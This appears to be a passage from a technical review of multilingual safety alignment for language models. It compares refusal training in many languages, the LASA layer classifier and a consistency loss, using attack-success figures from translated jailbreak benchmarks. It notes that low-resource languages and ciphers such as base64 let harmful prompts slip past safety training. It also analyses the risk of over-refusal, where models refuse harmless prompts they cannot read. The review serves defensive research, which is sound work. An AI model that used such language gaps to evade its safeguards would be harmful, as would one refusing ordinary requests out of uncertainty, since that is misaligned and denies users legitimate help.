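Neither project shows how many languages the training data need to include. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested this with RefusEU, a dataset covering 12 European languages, including English, German, Slovenian and Latvian. For each language, it has 1,400 test prompts and 2,889 training examples, each pairing a harmful prompt with a refusal and a harmful answer.

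The researchers started from versions of Llama-3.1 8B and 70B that complied with most harmful requests, so that they could see what the new training added. They then applied DPO with different mixes of languages:

| Training languages | 70B: attack success (%) | 8B: attack success (%) | 8B: answers in the prompt's language (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.9 | 59.4 | 91 |
| All 12 | 0.5 | 3.5 | 68 |
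| Six high-resource languages | 2.9 | 3.2 | 82 |
| English only | 5.1 | 2.5 | 69 |
| All except English | 2.0 | 2.1 | 71 |

For the larger model, training in all 12 languages worked best. After training in English alone, it still complied with 19.8% of harmful prompts in Slovenian, compared with 1.5% after training in all 12 languages. This is evidence that training in English alone isn't enough, but the 12-language mix also had twelve times as many examples, which may explain part of its advantage.

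In Krasnodębska and colleagues' own figures, the full mix had the highest attack success of the four mixes for the smaller 8B model, although they write that it was safest for both models. English-only training led to fewer successful attacks, but the 8B model often stopped answering in the user's language. It answered Slovak prompts in Slovak only 23% of the time. A refusal in the wrong language counts as safe, even if the user can't read it. The 70B model almost always answered in the language of the prompt.

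Safety training in a single language transferred unevenly to others. The 8B model complied with 6% of harmful prompts in Latvian after training only in English, but with 35% in English after training only in Latvian. This resembles Ivanova's finding that refusal directions transfer better from languages in which a model refuses reliably than from languages in which it doesn't.

Multilingual training barely changed scores on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, which fell by about 0.3 points on average in both models with the full mix. But in a small test of everyday writing tasks, with 50 prompts per language, a judge model rated how well each answer did what the prompt asked, on a scale from 1 to 5. In the six lower-resource languages, the 70B model's average fell from 4.15 to 3.31 after training on all 12 languages, although its fluency improved. Multiple-choice tests can therefore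 miss damage that users would notice. The model may also have become too cautious, since every preferred answer in RefusEU is a refusal, but the study did not test for over-refusal.

### The case for and against

Training on answers has a practical advantage because developers can use their existing training tools and don't have to find the right layer, direction or neurons in the model. They can also teach things that English refusals may not cover, such as replying in the user's language or recognising a slur known only locally. When Neuwinger and colleagues compared local and generic versions of the same prompts, about 45% of the failures that appeared with only one version involved local names.

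Cheap translation also weakens the argument that multilingual safety data are too scarce. Zhao and colleagues needed only 100 prompts and a public translation service. A fair test of a representation method should therefore compare it with both English-only training and training on translated answers in many languages.

Translation errors can make a model less safe, but their effect depends on the training method. In one experiment, Zhao and colleagues used training data that Llama had translated itself. After training with a variant of DPO, attack success in Bengali was 80%, compared with 50% for the original model. After MPO on data from the same source, it was 9%. A loss with a fixed target therefore seems less sensitive to poor translations.

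Each added language also requires generating, checking and training on more data. Neuwinger and colleagues used 128 GPUs for a training run, even though their models had only 7 or 8 billion parameters. Their check by human experts covered only a quarter as many languages as the training data, with one or two experts per language.

The most obvious weakness of this approach is that it will always leave some languages out, but the training may protect those languages too. Neuwinger and colleagues tested 16 languages for which the safety training had included neither prompts nor answers. Average attack success in these languages fell from 16.0% to 2.1% in Llama, almost the same as in the trained languages, and from 11.0% to 2.3% in Apertus-8B. Some of the 16 are closely related to trained languages, as Galician is to Portuguese, but Basque and Georgian are not, and they improved just as much.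 Training on answers in enough languages may therefore make refusal depend on features shared across languages, without anyone having to choose a layer.

The transfer was weaker in the African languages left out of training. Apertus-8B still gave harmful answers to 9.7% of prompts in Zulu, down from 12.4%, and to 6.9% in Hausa, down from 11.1%. Developers can use models to add such languages to the training data only if one model can write them well and another can check the result. Otherwise, they have to pay native speakers or rely on transfer from other languages.

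## Training refusal at the layer where meaning dominates: LASA

Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training in 44 languages also protects many languages it leaves out. LASA (Language-Agnostic Semantic Alignment) aims for similar protection from training data in only three. Yang and colleagues, from Tsinghua University and Alibaba, presented the method in July 2026 at ACL, a leading conference on language processing. It has three stages:

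1. Find the layer where a model's hidden states depend most on meaning and least on language.
2. Train a small classifier to detect harmful prompts from the hidden states at that layer.
3. Fine-tune the model to answer with the classifier's result as an extra input.

If a Swahili prompt and its English translation have similar hidden states at the chosen layer, a classifier trained to detect harm in English should also work in Swahili.

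### Finding the layer

Yang and colleagues translate a set of prompts into several languages and record the hidden state of each version at every layer. They then group these hidden states by meaning, with all translations of one prompt together, and separately by language, with all prompts in one language together.

The Silhouette score, which Wang and colleagues used for harmful and harmless prompts, measures how well each grouping fits the hidden states. The formula is s = (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is still the average distance from a hidden state to the others in its group. Because there are usually more than two groups here, b is the average distance to the nearest other group. A negative score means that a hidden state is closer to another group than to its own.

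The semantic bottleneck is the layer l with the largest difference between the two scores:

L* = argmax over l of [ S_meaning(l) − S_language(l) ]

In an invented example of the rule, two prompts are each written in English and Swahili, and their four hidden states form the corners of a rectangle at each layer. The length of one side is the distance between translations of the same prompt, and the length of the other is the distance between different prompts in the same language.

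| Layer | Distance between translations | Distance between prompts | Diagonal | S_meaning | S_language | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 12 | 5 | 13 | −0.25 | 0.60 | −0.85 |
| Middle | 5 | 12 | 13 | 0.60 | −0.25 | 0.85 |
| Late | 4 | 3 | 5 | 0.00 | 0.33 | −0.33 |

In the middle layer, each hidden state is 5 away from its translation, 12 away from the other prompt in the same language, and 13 away from the other prompt in the other language. Grouping by meaning gives a = 5, b = (12 + 13) / 2 = 12.5 and s = 7.5 / 12.5 = 0.60. Grouping by language gives a = 12, b = (5 + 13) / 2 = 9 and s = −3 / 12 = −0.25. The difference between the two scores is largest in this layer, so the rule selects it.

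Yang and colleagues found the bottleneck at these depths in real models:

| Model | Layers | Bottleneck | Relative depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32 | 14 | 44% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 19 | 68% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 48 | 29 | 60% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64 | 29 | 45% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 21 | 58% |
| Qwen3-14B | 40 | 25 | 63% |
| Qwen3-32B | 64 | 42 | 66% |

The bottleneck's depth varies considerably, even between models of the same family, so developers would have to measure it for each model. The choice of translation software had little effect on where the bottleneck appeared in Llama.

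Independent work supports the general pattern. *Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders* (2025) found mostly language-specific features in early and late layers and shared ones in the middle, although features for determiners and prepositions stayed language-specific.

But the bottleneck still contains information about language. *CLaS-Bench* (2026) reports that simple classifiers could identify a text's language from Llama-3.1-8B's hidden states with over 99% accuracy from layer 14 onward. LASA selects layer 14 in this model. *How Language Directions Align with Token Geometry in Multilingual LLMs* (2025) found accuracy above 90% in six models, in every layer after the embedding layer. These results agree with what Martins and Dunn found in a smaller Llama model.

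The rectangle shows how this is compatible with a low language score. In the middle layer, the English and Swahili prompts still lie on opposite sides, so a classifier could tell them apart perfectly. The language score is low only because the prompts differ more in meaning than in language. Training the harm classifier in three languages makes it less likely to depend on the difference between languages.

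### Detecting harm at that layer

The classifier is a small neural network that Yang and colleagues call the Safety Semantic Interpreter. It takes the hidden state of a prompt at the bottleneck and produces a number z. The logistic function σ turns z into an estimated probability that the prompt is harmful. Training minimises

−[ s · log σ(z) + (1 − s) · log(1 − σ(z)) ]

where s is 1 for a harmful prompt and 0 for a harmless one. The model's own weights stay fixed at this stage. By the paper's estimate, the classifier adds about 0.26% to the parameters of a model with 32 layers.

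The training data are in English, Chinese and Korean. The safety examples come from PKU-SafeRLHF, a publicly available safety dataset, and the general examples come from UltraFeedback, a collection of ordinary instructions with rated answers. Because the classifier doesn't write text, developers can train it on large amounts of varied data without harming the model's fluency.

Yang and colleagues use plots of English and Swahili prompts to explain why a middle layer should help. In early and late layers, the two languages form separate clusters, each with its own boundary between harmful and harmless prompts. A classifier trained in English would learn the English boundary, which may not separate Swahili prompts correctly. In the middle layers, harmful prompts in both languages cluster together. However, the plots reduce thousands of dimensions to two, which can distort distances.

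The rule for choosing the layer uses no information about harm, so the layer it selects may not be the best one for detecting harm. In Qwen2.5-7B, LASA uses layer 19. *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* found that, in the same model, classifiers trained in English were best at distinguishing harmful prompts from plainly innocent ones at layer 13, but layer 23 was best when the harmless prompts resembled harmful ones.

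### Fine-tuning with a written warning

The third stage fine-tunes the model itself. Yang and colleagues mainly use KTO, the preference loss for individually labelled answers, and add the classifier's output z to the input. The loss depends on

log [ P(y | x, z) / P_ref(y | x, z) ]

where P_ref comes from a frozen copy of the model, as in DPO. Training raises this quantity for desirable answers and lowers it for undesirable ones. For harmful prompts, the desirable answers are explicit refusals that GPT-4o wrote.

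The model receives z as a written sentence, not as the number the formula suggests. When the classifier detects harm, the system inserts the warning "Harmful query detected. I should refuse this request" before the model answers. The rest of the sentence calls for a safe response in the user's language. The system adds nothing if the classifier detects no harm.

Part of LASA's effect therefore comes from detecting harm and then instructing the model to refuse. Many models would probably follow such an instruction to some extent without any fine-tuning. The classifier also has to run alongside the model. Anyone who can download the weights could leave the classifier out, and the paper does not test how safe the model would be without it.

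The classifier may also become mismatched to the model during fine-tuning, because it learns from the original model's hidden states and stays fixed while the weights that produce them change. Yang and colleagues used very low learning rates, so the change may be small.

### Results with three training languages

Yang and colleagues tested LASA in ten languages. Neither the classifier nor the model was trained on prompts or answers in seven of them. Translations into some of those seven may still have influenced the choice of layer, since the paper illustrates the bottleneck with prompts in English, Swahili and Bengali.

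The test prompts came from MultiJail and from HarmBench, an English set of harmful requests that the researchers translated. GPT-4o judged the answers, though it agreed with human labels less often in Swahili than in the other languages. The table shows attack success rates in per cent for LASA and six other training methods, including the preference losses MPO, ORPO and CPO. All of them used training data in the same three languages.

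| Training | Llama-3.1-8B, MultiJail average | Llama-3.1-8B, HarmBench average | Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail average | Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench average | Qwen2.5-7B, MultiJail in Swahili | Qwen2.5-7B, HarmBench in Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 21.0 | 28.4 | 12.5 | 25.1 | 56 | 86 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 7.3 | 9.7 | 7.4 | 10.3 | 51 | 67 |
| DPO | 9.3 | 13.6 | 8.2 | 14.5 | 47 | 70 |
| KTO | 3.4 | 5.4 | 7.8 | 13.5 | 57 | 73 |
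| ORPO | 5.1 | 4.3 | 6.4 | 7.5 | 45 | 56 |
| CPO | 7.3 | 10.6 | 9.0 | 17.5 | 44 | 79 |
| MPO | 5.3 | 7.6 | 8.1 | 14.7 | 46 | 72 |
| LASA | 1.7 | 3.9 | 2.5 | 5.6 | 13 | 25 |

The Llama figures for DPO come from the paper's full results. The main table lists lower averages, 6.6% and 10.9%, and a Swahili rate on MultiJail of 19% instead of 29%.

LASA has the lowest average in every comparison. On MultiJail, it cut Qwen's Swahili rate to 13%, and no other method got it below 44%. It cut Llama's Swahili rate from 46% to 8%, while KTO cut it to 19%.

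Most of LASA's advantage comes from Swahili. In the eight languages other than Swahili and Bengali, Qwen's average on MultiJail was 0.9% after LASA and 1.3% after KTO. In Bengali, LASA reduced Qwen's MultiJail rate to 5%, compared with 11% after KTO, but on HarmBench it did no better than the best alternatives. Qwen's Bengali rate on HarmBench was 16% after LASA and 14% after ORPO, while Llama's was 17% after LASA and 15% after both KTO and ORPO.

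Nearly all the rates for single languages are whole percentages, which suggests about 100 prompts per language. With that many prompts, a rate of 13% would have a margin of error of about seven points. The gain in Swahili is much too large to be due to chance, but the small differences in Bengali on HarmBench could be.

Some of Qwen's safe answers in Swahili are not clear refusals. The paper translates one as "Sorry, I don't know what to ask for before". Such an answer is harmless, but the user can't tell from it that the model has refused, or why.

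The comparison is a fair test of transfer, because every method had data in the same languages. It doesn't show whether LASA is better than adding Swahili to the training data. LASA's 8% for Llama is lower than the 11% that MPO reached with Swahili data, but the two studies counted successful attacks differently.

LASA also worked in larger models. Average attack success was about 4% across Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The Qwen3 models ran with reasoning mode turned off.

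### How much the choice of layer matters

Yang and colleagues tested whether the choice of layer matters by training classifiers on other layers of Llama, two near the input and two near the output. The attack success rate, averaged over both test sets, was lowest with the bottleneck layer, at 2.8%. It rose towards either end of the model and reached 8.0% with the final layer.

That is worse than the 4.4% measured after KTO with no classifier, so adding a poor classifier made the model less safe. One likely reason is that the model learns to rely on the warning. If most harmful prompts in training come with a warning, the model gets few examples of refusing without one. It may then comply whenever the classifier misses a harmful prompt.

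The experiment shows that a middle layer works better than layers near either end. The researchers didn't compare the bottleneck with its neighbours, so it's unclear whether the Silhouette rule finds the best middle layer. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reached a different conclusion about which layer to use for its own training method.

Middle layers may also be better for detecting harm in any language. *LLM Safety From Within* (2026) found that simple harm classifiers performed better on middle layers than on the final one, and that combining neurons from several layers improved on single-layer classifiers by 8 points. Some of LASA's advantage over the final layer could therefore come from middle layers representing harm better in general, rather than from languages sharing representations. If sharing is the main reason, the choice of layer should matter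 much more in Swahili than in English.

### Separating the classifier from the fine-tuning

LASA combines a classifier, a written warning and fine-tuning, and the published experiments don't fully separate their effects. For Qwen in Swahili, the attack success rates on MultiJail leave one combination untested:

| | No warning | Warning when the classifier detects harm |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 56% | Not tested |
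| Model fine-tuned with KTO | 57% | 13% (LASA) |

KTO alone didn't help in Swahili, so the improvement must depend on the classifier and its warning. The missing test is to give the original model the same classifier and warning. If attack success fell to about 13%, the fine-tuning would add little safety in Swahili. If it stayed near 56%, the model would need the fine-tuning to act on the warning.

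A second useful test would be to switch off the classifier in the finished LASA model. This would show whether the training changed how the model itself responds to harmful Swahili prompts, or only how it responds to the classifier's warning.

Replacing KTO with other losses gives indirect evidence that the choice of fine-tuning method is less important. The table shows attack success in per cent, averaged over the two test sets:

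| Loss in the third stage | Llama, ten languages | Llama, Swahili | Qwen, ten languages | Qwen, Swahili |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KTO | 2.8 | 12.0 | 4.1 | 19.0 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 4.0 | 19.0 | 3.2 | 15.5 |
| ORPO | 2.9 | 18.5 | 3.7 | 28.5 |

The overall averages are similar, and Yang and colleagues conclude that most of the gain comes from the bottleneck and the classifier. But the Swahili rates differ by up to 13 points, so the loss still matters in the language where LASA helps most.

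By a rough calculation, a classifier that caught between 77% and 87% of harmful Swahili prompts would be enough to explain the whole improvement. Suppose the LASA model always refuses after a warning. The harmful Swahili prompts it still complies with, 13% of the total, must then all be ones the classifier missed. If the model complied with every missed prompt, the classifier missed 13% of harmful prompts. If it complied with only 57% of missed prompts, the overall rate after KTO, the classifier missed about 23%.

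Other research suggests that this is achievable. In *OMNIGUARD*, Verma, Hines and colleagues (2025) trained a harm classifier on the hidden states of Llama-3.3-70B without changing the model. They chose layer 57 of 81 because the hidden states of translations were most similar there, compared with those of unrelated sentences. The training data consisted of 2,800 English examples and their translations, covering half of the study's 73 languages.

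The classifier detected 93.8% of the harmful prompts in MultiJail. If a developer blocked every prompt it flagged, about 6% of the harmful prompts would reach the model, which might still refuse some of them. The model is much larger than those in the LASA study, and the training covered many more languages, so the result doesn't measure how well LASA's classifier works, but it does show that detection alone can provide much of the protection. Comparing LASA with simple blocking would show what its fine-tuning adds, such as clearer refusals or better protection when the classifier fails.

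### Comprehension and the detection of harm

LASA can only transfer safety to languages the model understands reasonably well. Yang and colleagues examined this by comparing the classifier's accuracy in Swahili with the model's score on a Swahili version of MMLU, the general-knowledge test. Across Qwen2.5 models of different sizes, the relationship fitted the curve

A_safety = c · (1 − a · e^(−b · A_MMLU))

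Here A_safety is the classifier's accuracy, A_MMLU is the model's knowledge score, and a, b and c are constants chosen to fit the data. The constant c is the curve's upper limit on accuracy. Each extra point on MMLU closes the same fraction of the remaining distance to c, so the gains shrink as the score rises. For example, if c were 95% and every ten MMLU points halved the distance, accuracy would rise from 75% to 85% with the first ten points and to 90% with the next ten.

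The curve explained 98.8% of the variation for Swahili, and similar curves for Thai and for Qwen3 models explained about 90% on average. The close fit is less impressive because the curve has three adjustable constants and the paper lists only six sizes of Qwen2.5. Larger models also differ from smaller ones in many ways besides their knowledge of Swahili, so the fit doesn't show that better comprehension causes better detection.

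Comparing languages within one model avoids the problem of size. Verma and colleagues did this with 53 natural languages and 20 ciphers, including simple letter substitutions and computer encodings such as base64. Their classifier was 86% accurate on the natural languages and 73% accurate on the ciphers. The model's representations of a sentence and its enciphered version were also much less similar than its representations of two natural-language translations. These results support the link between comprehension and detection, although ciphers are a more extreme case than low-resource languages.

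### General ability and over-refusal

Yang and colleagues report that LASA preserves general ability. Their table seems to have two column headings in the wrong order. It lists scores such as 87.2 under MT-Bench, which has a maximum of 10, and scores such as 7.41 under MGSM, a mathematics test scored in per cent. With the headings swapped back, the results are:

| Test | Llama before | Llama with LASA | Qwen before | Qwen with LASA |
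|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, English (%) | 65.0 | 65.0 | 67.5 | 70.0 |
| MMLU, other languages (%) | 48.5 | 50.0 | 48.8 | 58.3 |
| MGSM, English (%) | 87.2 | 88.8 | 91.6 | 91.2 |
| MGSM, other languages (%) | 66.3 | 67.3 | 61.1 | 59.4 |
| MT-Bench, English (1–10) | 7.41 | 7.54 | 7.89 | 7.80 |
| MT-Bench, other languages (1–10) | 5.69 | 5.94 | 6.41 | 6.21 |

Llama's scores stayed the same or rose slightly. Qwen's fell slightly in mathematics and conversation, but its MMLU score in other languages rose by 9.5 points. Safety training is unlikely to have taught the model that much general knowledge. A change in how it formats its answers, or a small sample of questions, is a more plausible explanation. The paper also averages the three tests even though they use different scales, and Qwen's apparent overall gain comes entirely from MMLU.

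These tests are a weak check for over-refusal, because mathematics and general-knowledge questions rarely resemble harmful requests. The paper includes no over-refusal benchmark, which is an important omission because every false alarm in LASA gives the model an explicit instruction to refuse.

The drop from 0.991 to 0.786 that *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide* found in Swahili suggests that false alarms could be common in low-resource languages. Suppose the classifier's outputs for harmful and harmless prompts are normally distributed with the same spread, and a developer sets the threshold to catch 80% of harmful prompts. The classifier would then flag fewer than 1% of the plainly innocent prompts but about 39% of the harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones.

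LASA's classifier uses a different layer and three training languages, so its actual rate could be higher or lower. Measuring it would only require harmless Swahili prompts that resemble harmful ones.

### Harm that a prompt only implies

LASA also depends on the harmful meaning being present in the hidden state at the bottleneck. Yang and colleagues tested this with prompts that replace some words with emojis. In some, the emojis stood fairly directly for the missing words, as in a request for a program that spreads malware. In others, the connection was loose, and the model had to work out the meaning in several steps. Attack success rates, in per cent, were:

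| Emoji prompts | No training | Supervised fine-tuning | KTO | ORPO | MPO | LASA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close to the original meaning | 29 | 4 | 7 | 3 | 10 | 3 |
| Far from the original meaning | 33 | 10 | 15 | 4 | 21 | 11 |

LASA matched the best alternative when the meaning was clear, but ORPO did much better when the meaning was only implied. Some of the apparent failures may be harmless. In the paper's example of an unsafe answer, the original request was for help buying illegal drugs online, but the model only interpreted the emojis as symbols of risk and investigation. The paper's discussion describes this answer as safe.

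The classifier also has only two categories, harmful and harmless. Yang and colleagues left out requests that could be either, depending on how the model answers, such as those where a good response would give general information but withhold dangerous details. They suggest that future versions could use several categories or a continuous measure of risk. The classifier already produces a continuous score, but LASA uses it only to decide whether to add the warning.

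## Making translations of a prompt look alike inside the model: the consistency loss

LASA looks for a layer where translations of a prompt already have similar hidden states. Bu and colleagues (ICLR 2026) instead train the model to make them similar. They add one term, the Multi-Lingual Consistency loss, to ordinary safety training in English. This loss falls as the hidden states of a prompt's translations become more similar. If a harmful Swahili request has nearly the same hidden state as its English version, teaching the model to refuse in English should also make it refuse in Swahili.

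The method needs translated prompts but no translated answers, whereas MPO needs both.

### From ten prompts to one loss

The training data come from PKU-SafeRLHF, which LASA also used. Bu and colleagues kept 2,835 English prompts that each had one safe and one unsafe answer. GPT-4o translated the prompts into Chinese, Russian, Japanese, Arabic, Bengali, Swahili, Urdu, Pashto and Kurdish. For each prompt, training then goes through these steps:

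1. Run the model on all ten versions and take the hidden state h of the last prompt token at a chosen layer, by default the final one.
2. Convert each h into a shorter vector r = W·h + b, where W and b are learned along with the model.
3. Scale each r to length 1.
4. Place the ten vectors side by side as the columns of a matrix Z.

If all the columns of Z point along a single line, Z has rank one. Its singular values, σ₁ ≥ σ₂ ≥ …, measure how close Z is to rank one. σ₁² is the largest possible sum of the squared projections of the columns onto a single direction. σ₂² is the largest such sum for a direction at right angles to the first, and so on.

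Because every column has length 1, the squares of the singular values always add up to the number of languages, m. If σ₁ grows, the others have to shrink. At rank one, σ₁ equals √m and the rest are zero. The loss for one prompt is

L_cons = −log [ exp(σ₁/τ) / Σⱼ exp(σⱼ/τ) ]

where the temperature τ controls how sharply the loss distinguishes σ₁ from the others. The full training loss is

L = L_safety + λ · L_cons

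In the main experiments L_safety is the DPO loss on English prompts and answers, and λ sets the weight of the consistency term.

L_cons draws the vectors towards whichever direction they already share most, without favouring English. English is the anchor language because the safety loss trains the model's answers only in English.

### The loss with two languages

With only two languages, the singular values depend on the angle θ between the two vectors:

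σ₁ = √(1 + |cos θ|), σ₂ = √(1 − |cos θ|)

When the two vectors are 60 degrees apart, their cosine is 0.5, so the singular values are √1.5 ≈ 1.22 and √0.5 ≈ 0.71. With a temperature of 1, the loss is −log [ e^1.22 / (e^1.22 + e^0.71) ] ≈ 0.47. When the vectors point the same way, the singular values are 1.41 and 0, and the loss is about 0.22.

| Angle | σ₁ | σ₂ | Loss, τ = 1 | Loss, τ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
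| 0° | 1.41 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.001 |
| 60° | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 90° | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 120° | 1.22 | 0.71 | 0.47 | 0.07 |
| 180° | 1.41 | 0 | 0.22 | 0.001 |

Bu and colleagues found that higher temperatures made the model safer but harmed its other abilities more, and they recommend a value around 0.2. The last column suggests why. At 0.2, the loss is already small at 60 degrees, so reducing the angle further lowers it only slightly, and the model can keep some differences between languages.

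### What the loss leaves open

The table is symmetrical around 90 degrees, so vectors pointing in opposite directions give the same low loss as identical ones. If the vectors for two translations started out more than 90 degrees apart, training would push them further apart.

The loss also compares only translations of the same prompt, so it would be at its minimum if a request for a bomb recipe and a request for a bread recipe had the same vector in every language. Researchers call this collapse.

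Both gaps come from how Bu and colleagues adapted the loss. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2025) used it in *Principled Multimodal Representation Learning* to match video, sound and text from the same clip. Their derivation assumes that matching vectors are never more than 90 degrees apart. They also added a second loss that pushes different clips apart to prevent collapse. The safety version omits both the assumption and the second loss.

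Opposite vectors don't seem to be a problem in practice. After training, Bu and colleagues found uniformly high similarity across all ten languages on 20 test prompts. But they reported similarity only between translations of the same prompt, so their results don't rule out collapse, which would make different prompts similar too.

There is some reason to think full collapse is unlikely. When Liu and colleagues removed the loss that separates clips, accuracy at finding the right video for a text fell by only 0.4 to 2.4 percentage points, though another loss that penalises mismatches apparently stayed in place. The English safety training should also help, because the model has to keep English prompts distinct to predict preferred answers that respond to particular requests. If each Swahili prompt moves towards its own English version, the Swahili prompts should stay distinct too.

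This protection is weakest against over-refusal. The training set contains only prompts that a model had answered unsafely, so the loss never matches a harmless Swahili request to its English version. The model could lower the training loss either by learning to refuse harmful Swahili prompts or by learning to refuse Swahili prompts in general.

A model can also reach a low consistency loss without changing how it represents prompts. If the learned vector b is much longer than W·h, r points in nearly the same direction for every prompt. The large changes in behaviour show that training didn't rely only on this shortcut, but a low consistency loss alone is not evidence of shared meaning.

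### Safety in the training languages

The first test used 180 held-out prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, with GPT-4o as the judge. The table gives the percentage of safe answers.

| Model and training | English | Bengali | Swahili | Urdu | Pashto | Kurdish | Mean of ten | Pairwise agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, none | 93.3 | 53.3 | 6.1 | 33.9 | 21.1 | 12.2 | 59.6 | 0.50 |
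| DPO | 99.4 | 70.6 | 7.2 | 50.6 | 30.0 | 17.2 | 66.4 | 0.54 |
| DPO and consistency loss | 99.4 | 95.0 | 92.8 | 92.8 | 91.1 | 97.2 | 95.9 | 0.97 |
| Gemma-2-9B, none | 95.6 | 92.2 | 94.4 | 93.9 | 41.1 | 18.9 | 81.8 | 0.74 |
| DPO | 95.0 | 92.0 | 90.9 | 92.5 | 48.7 | 16.6 | 81.5 | 0.78 |
| DPO and consistency loss | 98.3 | 95.6 | 95.6 | 97.2 | 95.0 | 95.0 | 96.8 | 1.00 |

English DPO alone raised Qwen's share of safe answers in Swahili only from 6.1% to 7.2%. Adding the consistency loss raised it to 92.8%. Gemma was already safe in Swahili but not in Pashto or Kurdish, and the loss made it safe in those languages too. The loss also improved safety when Bu and colleagues replaced DPO with supervised fine-tuning or either of two other preference losses, though it helped less with the weaker methods.

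The last column measures whether a model treats the same request alike in different languages. For a prompt q in m languages, with v_i the judge's verdict on the answer in language i, pairwise agreement is

PAG(q) = 2 / (m(m − 1)) · Σ_{i<j} 1[v_i = v_j]

This score is the share of language pairs with the same verdict, averaged over all prompts. Ten languages make 45 pairs. If nine answers are safe and one is unsafe, 36 pairs agree and the score is 0.80. An even split gives the lowest possible score, 0.44, so the untrained Qwen's 0.50 is close to the minimum. A model scores 1 whether it complies with everything or refuses everything, so judging its safety also requires the safety rates.

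Gemma's final agreement score, 0.9989 before rounding, is too high to be consistent with the rest of the table. Gemma's safety rates in the ten languages differ by up to 3.4 points, so if all ten rates come from the same prompts, agreement cannot exceed about 0.985. The error is too small to affect the conclusion.

### Safety on MultiJail, including five new languages

Bu and colleagues also tested the models on MultiJail. In five of the languages the models had seen training prompts, but only English had answers too. In the other five (Korean, Italian, Javanese, Thai and Vietnamese), the safety training had included neither prompts nor answers. Average attack success rates, in per cent, were:

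| Training | Qwen, prompts seen | Qwen, nothing seen | Gemma, prompts seen | Gemma, nothing seen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.3 | 8.1 | 4.4 | 4.1 |
| DPO | 10.5 | 3.6 | 2.7 | 2.8 |
| MPO | 4.2 | 3.6 | 3.7 | 2.5 |
| DPO and consistency loss | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.4 |

The benefit clearly extends to new languages, but these five were an easy test because none had an attack success rate above 6% after DPO alone. LASA was tested on a harder case, Swahili, which its training left out and where ordinary methods fail. The consistency loss has no comparable result for a language in which the model was still very unsafe.

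The two benchmarks give very different results for Qwen's safety in Swahili. Before the additional training, Qwen gave safe answers to only 6% of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts, but harmful answers to only 31% of the MultiJail prompts. The results diverged further after MPO, with safe answers to 4% of the PKU-SafeRLHF prompts and harmful answers to 0.3% of the MultiJail prompts.

The instructions to the judge probably explain most of this. For MultiJail, GPT-4o could label an answer "invalid" if it was irrelevant or not a natural sentence, and such answers don't appear to count as successful attacks. For PKU-SafeRLHF, it gave higher marks to answers that followed the user's instructions and were harmless, so garbled Swahili could score badly. The rise from 7.2% to 92.8% therefore probably includes many cases where a clear refusal replaced nonsense rather than harmful advice. The drop in Swahili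 attack success on MultiJail, from 25.1% after DPO to 0.6% with the consistency loss, is a better guide to how much harm the method prevented.

The method also needs little data. DPO used about 0.59 million tokens, and adding the translated prompts, at under 50 tokens each, brought the total to about 1.8 million. MPO used about 15 million tokens on the same source data.

### Signs that the model refuses what it cannot read

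Bu and colleagues did not test over-refusal, but several of their results suggest it could be a problem in low-resource languages.

In some examples, the trained model refused but seemed unsure what the prompt meant. When a user asked in Swahili which country to bomb, the model before training named Kenya and then talked about maize. After training, it replied in English that the question seemed to be in Swahili and asked the user to rephrase it in English or another language. In a Bengali example about posting anthrax, the trained model also refused in English, but added that the Bengali word for "gloves" didn't seem to be related to anthrax or to known security practices. Bu and colleagues acknowledge that the model often replies in English to prompts in low-resource languages, and that uncertainty about the language leads it to block harmful requests. The same uncertainty could lead it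 to block harmless ones.

The choice of the final layer may explain why the model switches to English. The model converts the last prompt token's hidden state at that layer into the first token of its answer. If this state is nearly the same for a Swahili prompt and its English version, the model will tend to begin both answers with the same words, and an answer that begins with "I'm sorry" usually continues in English.

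In LASA's experiments, the classifier detected harm in Swahili less accurately in models that knew less Swahili. With the consistency loss, average safety over the ten languages varied little with model size. It was 94.1% in Qwen2.5-1.5B, 92.5% in the 3B model and 95.9% in the 7B model. In Urdu, the smallest model's score rose from 38% after DPO to 96% with the consistency loss. That model may understand Urdu well enough to recognise nearly every harmful request, but it would get the same score by refusing most Urdu prompts, harmful or not.

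The method also tolerates bad translations. Bu and colleagues corrupted 30% of the training sentences by cutting them short or inserting irrelevant text, and average safety stayed at 96.6%. They conclude that safety is a high-level property of meaning that survives moderate noise. That is possible, but a model that had learned to refuse prompts based on their language would be just as insensitive to the content of the translations.

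None of this proves that over-refusal rose. The trained models still answered multiple-choice questions in Swahili and Bengali, so they don't refuse everything in those languages. But such questions rarely resemble harmful requests. Bu and colleagues have released their code and data, so anyone with the hardware could repeat the training and test the model on harmless Swahili prompts.

### The cost to other abilities

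The models kept almost all of their English knowledge. Scores on MMLU went from 76.4% to 76.3% in Qwen and from 74.3% to 73.6% in Gemma. Bu and colleagues tested other languages with MMMLU-lite, which has nearly 20,000 questions in 14 languages. Qwen's average fell from 55.2% to 52.7%, while Gemma's rose from 49.3% to 54.6%.

They suggest that Gemma is less vulnerable to interference because its multilingual representations are more robust. This could explain why its score didn't fall, but not why it rose by more than five points. The increase was largest, at about seven points, in the nine languages absent from the safety training. As with Qwen's improvement after LASA, the cause is more likely a change in how the model formats its answers than new knowledge.

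Qwen's loss of 2.5 points was also the smallest among the variants that Bu and colleagues compared in their appendices:

| Qwen2.5-7B | Mean safety, ten languages (%) | MMMLU-lite (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 59.6 | 55.2 |
| DPO | 66.4 | 54.6 |
| DPO and consistency loss | 95.9 | 52.7 |
| Without the learned projection W | 98.1 | 47.4 |
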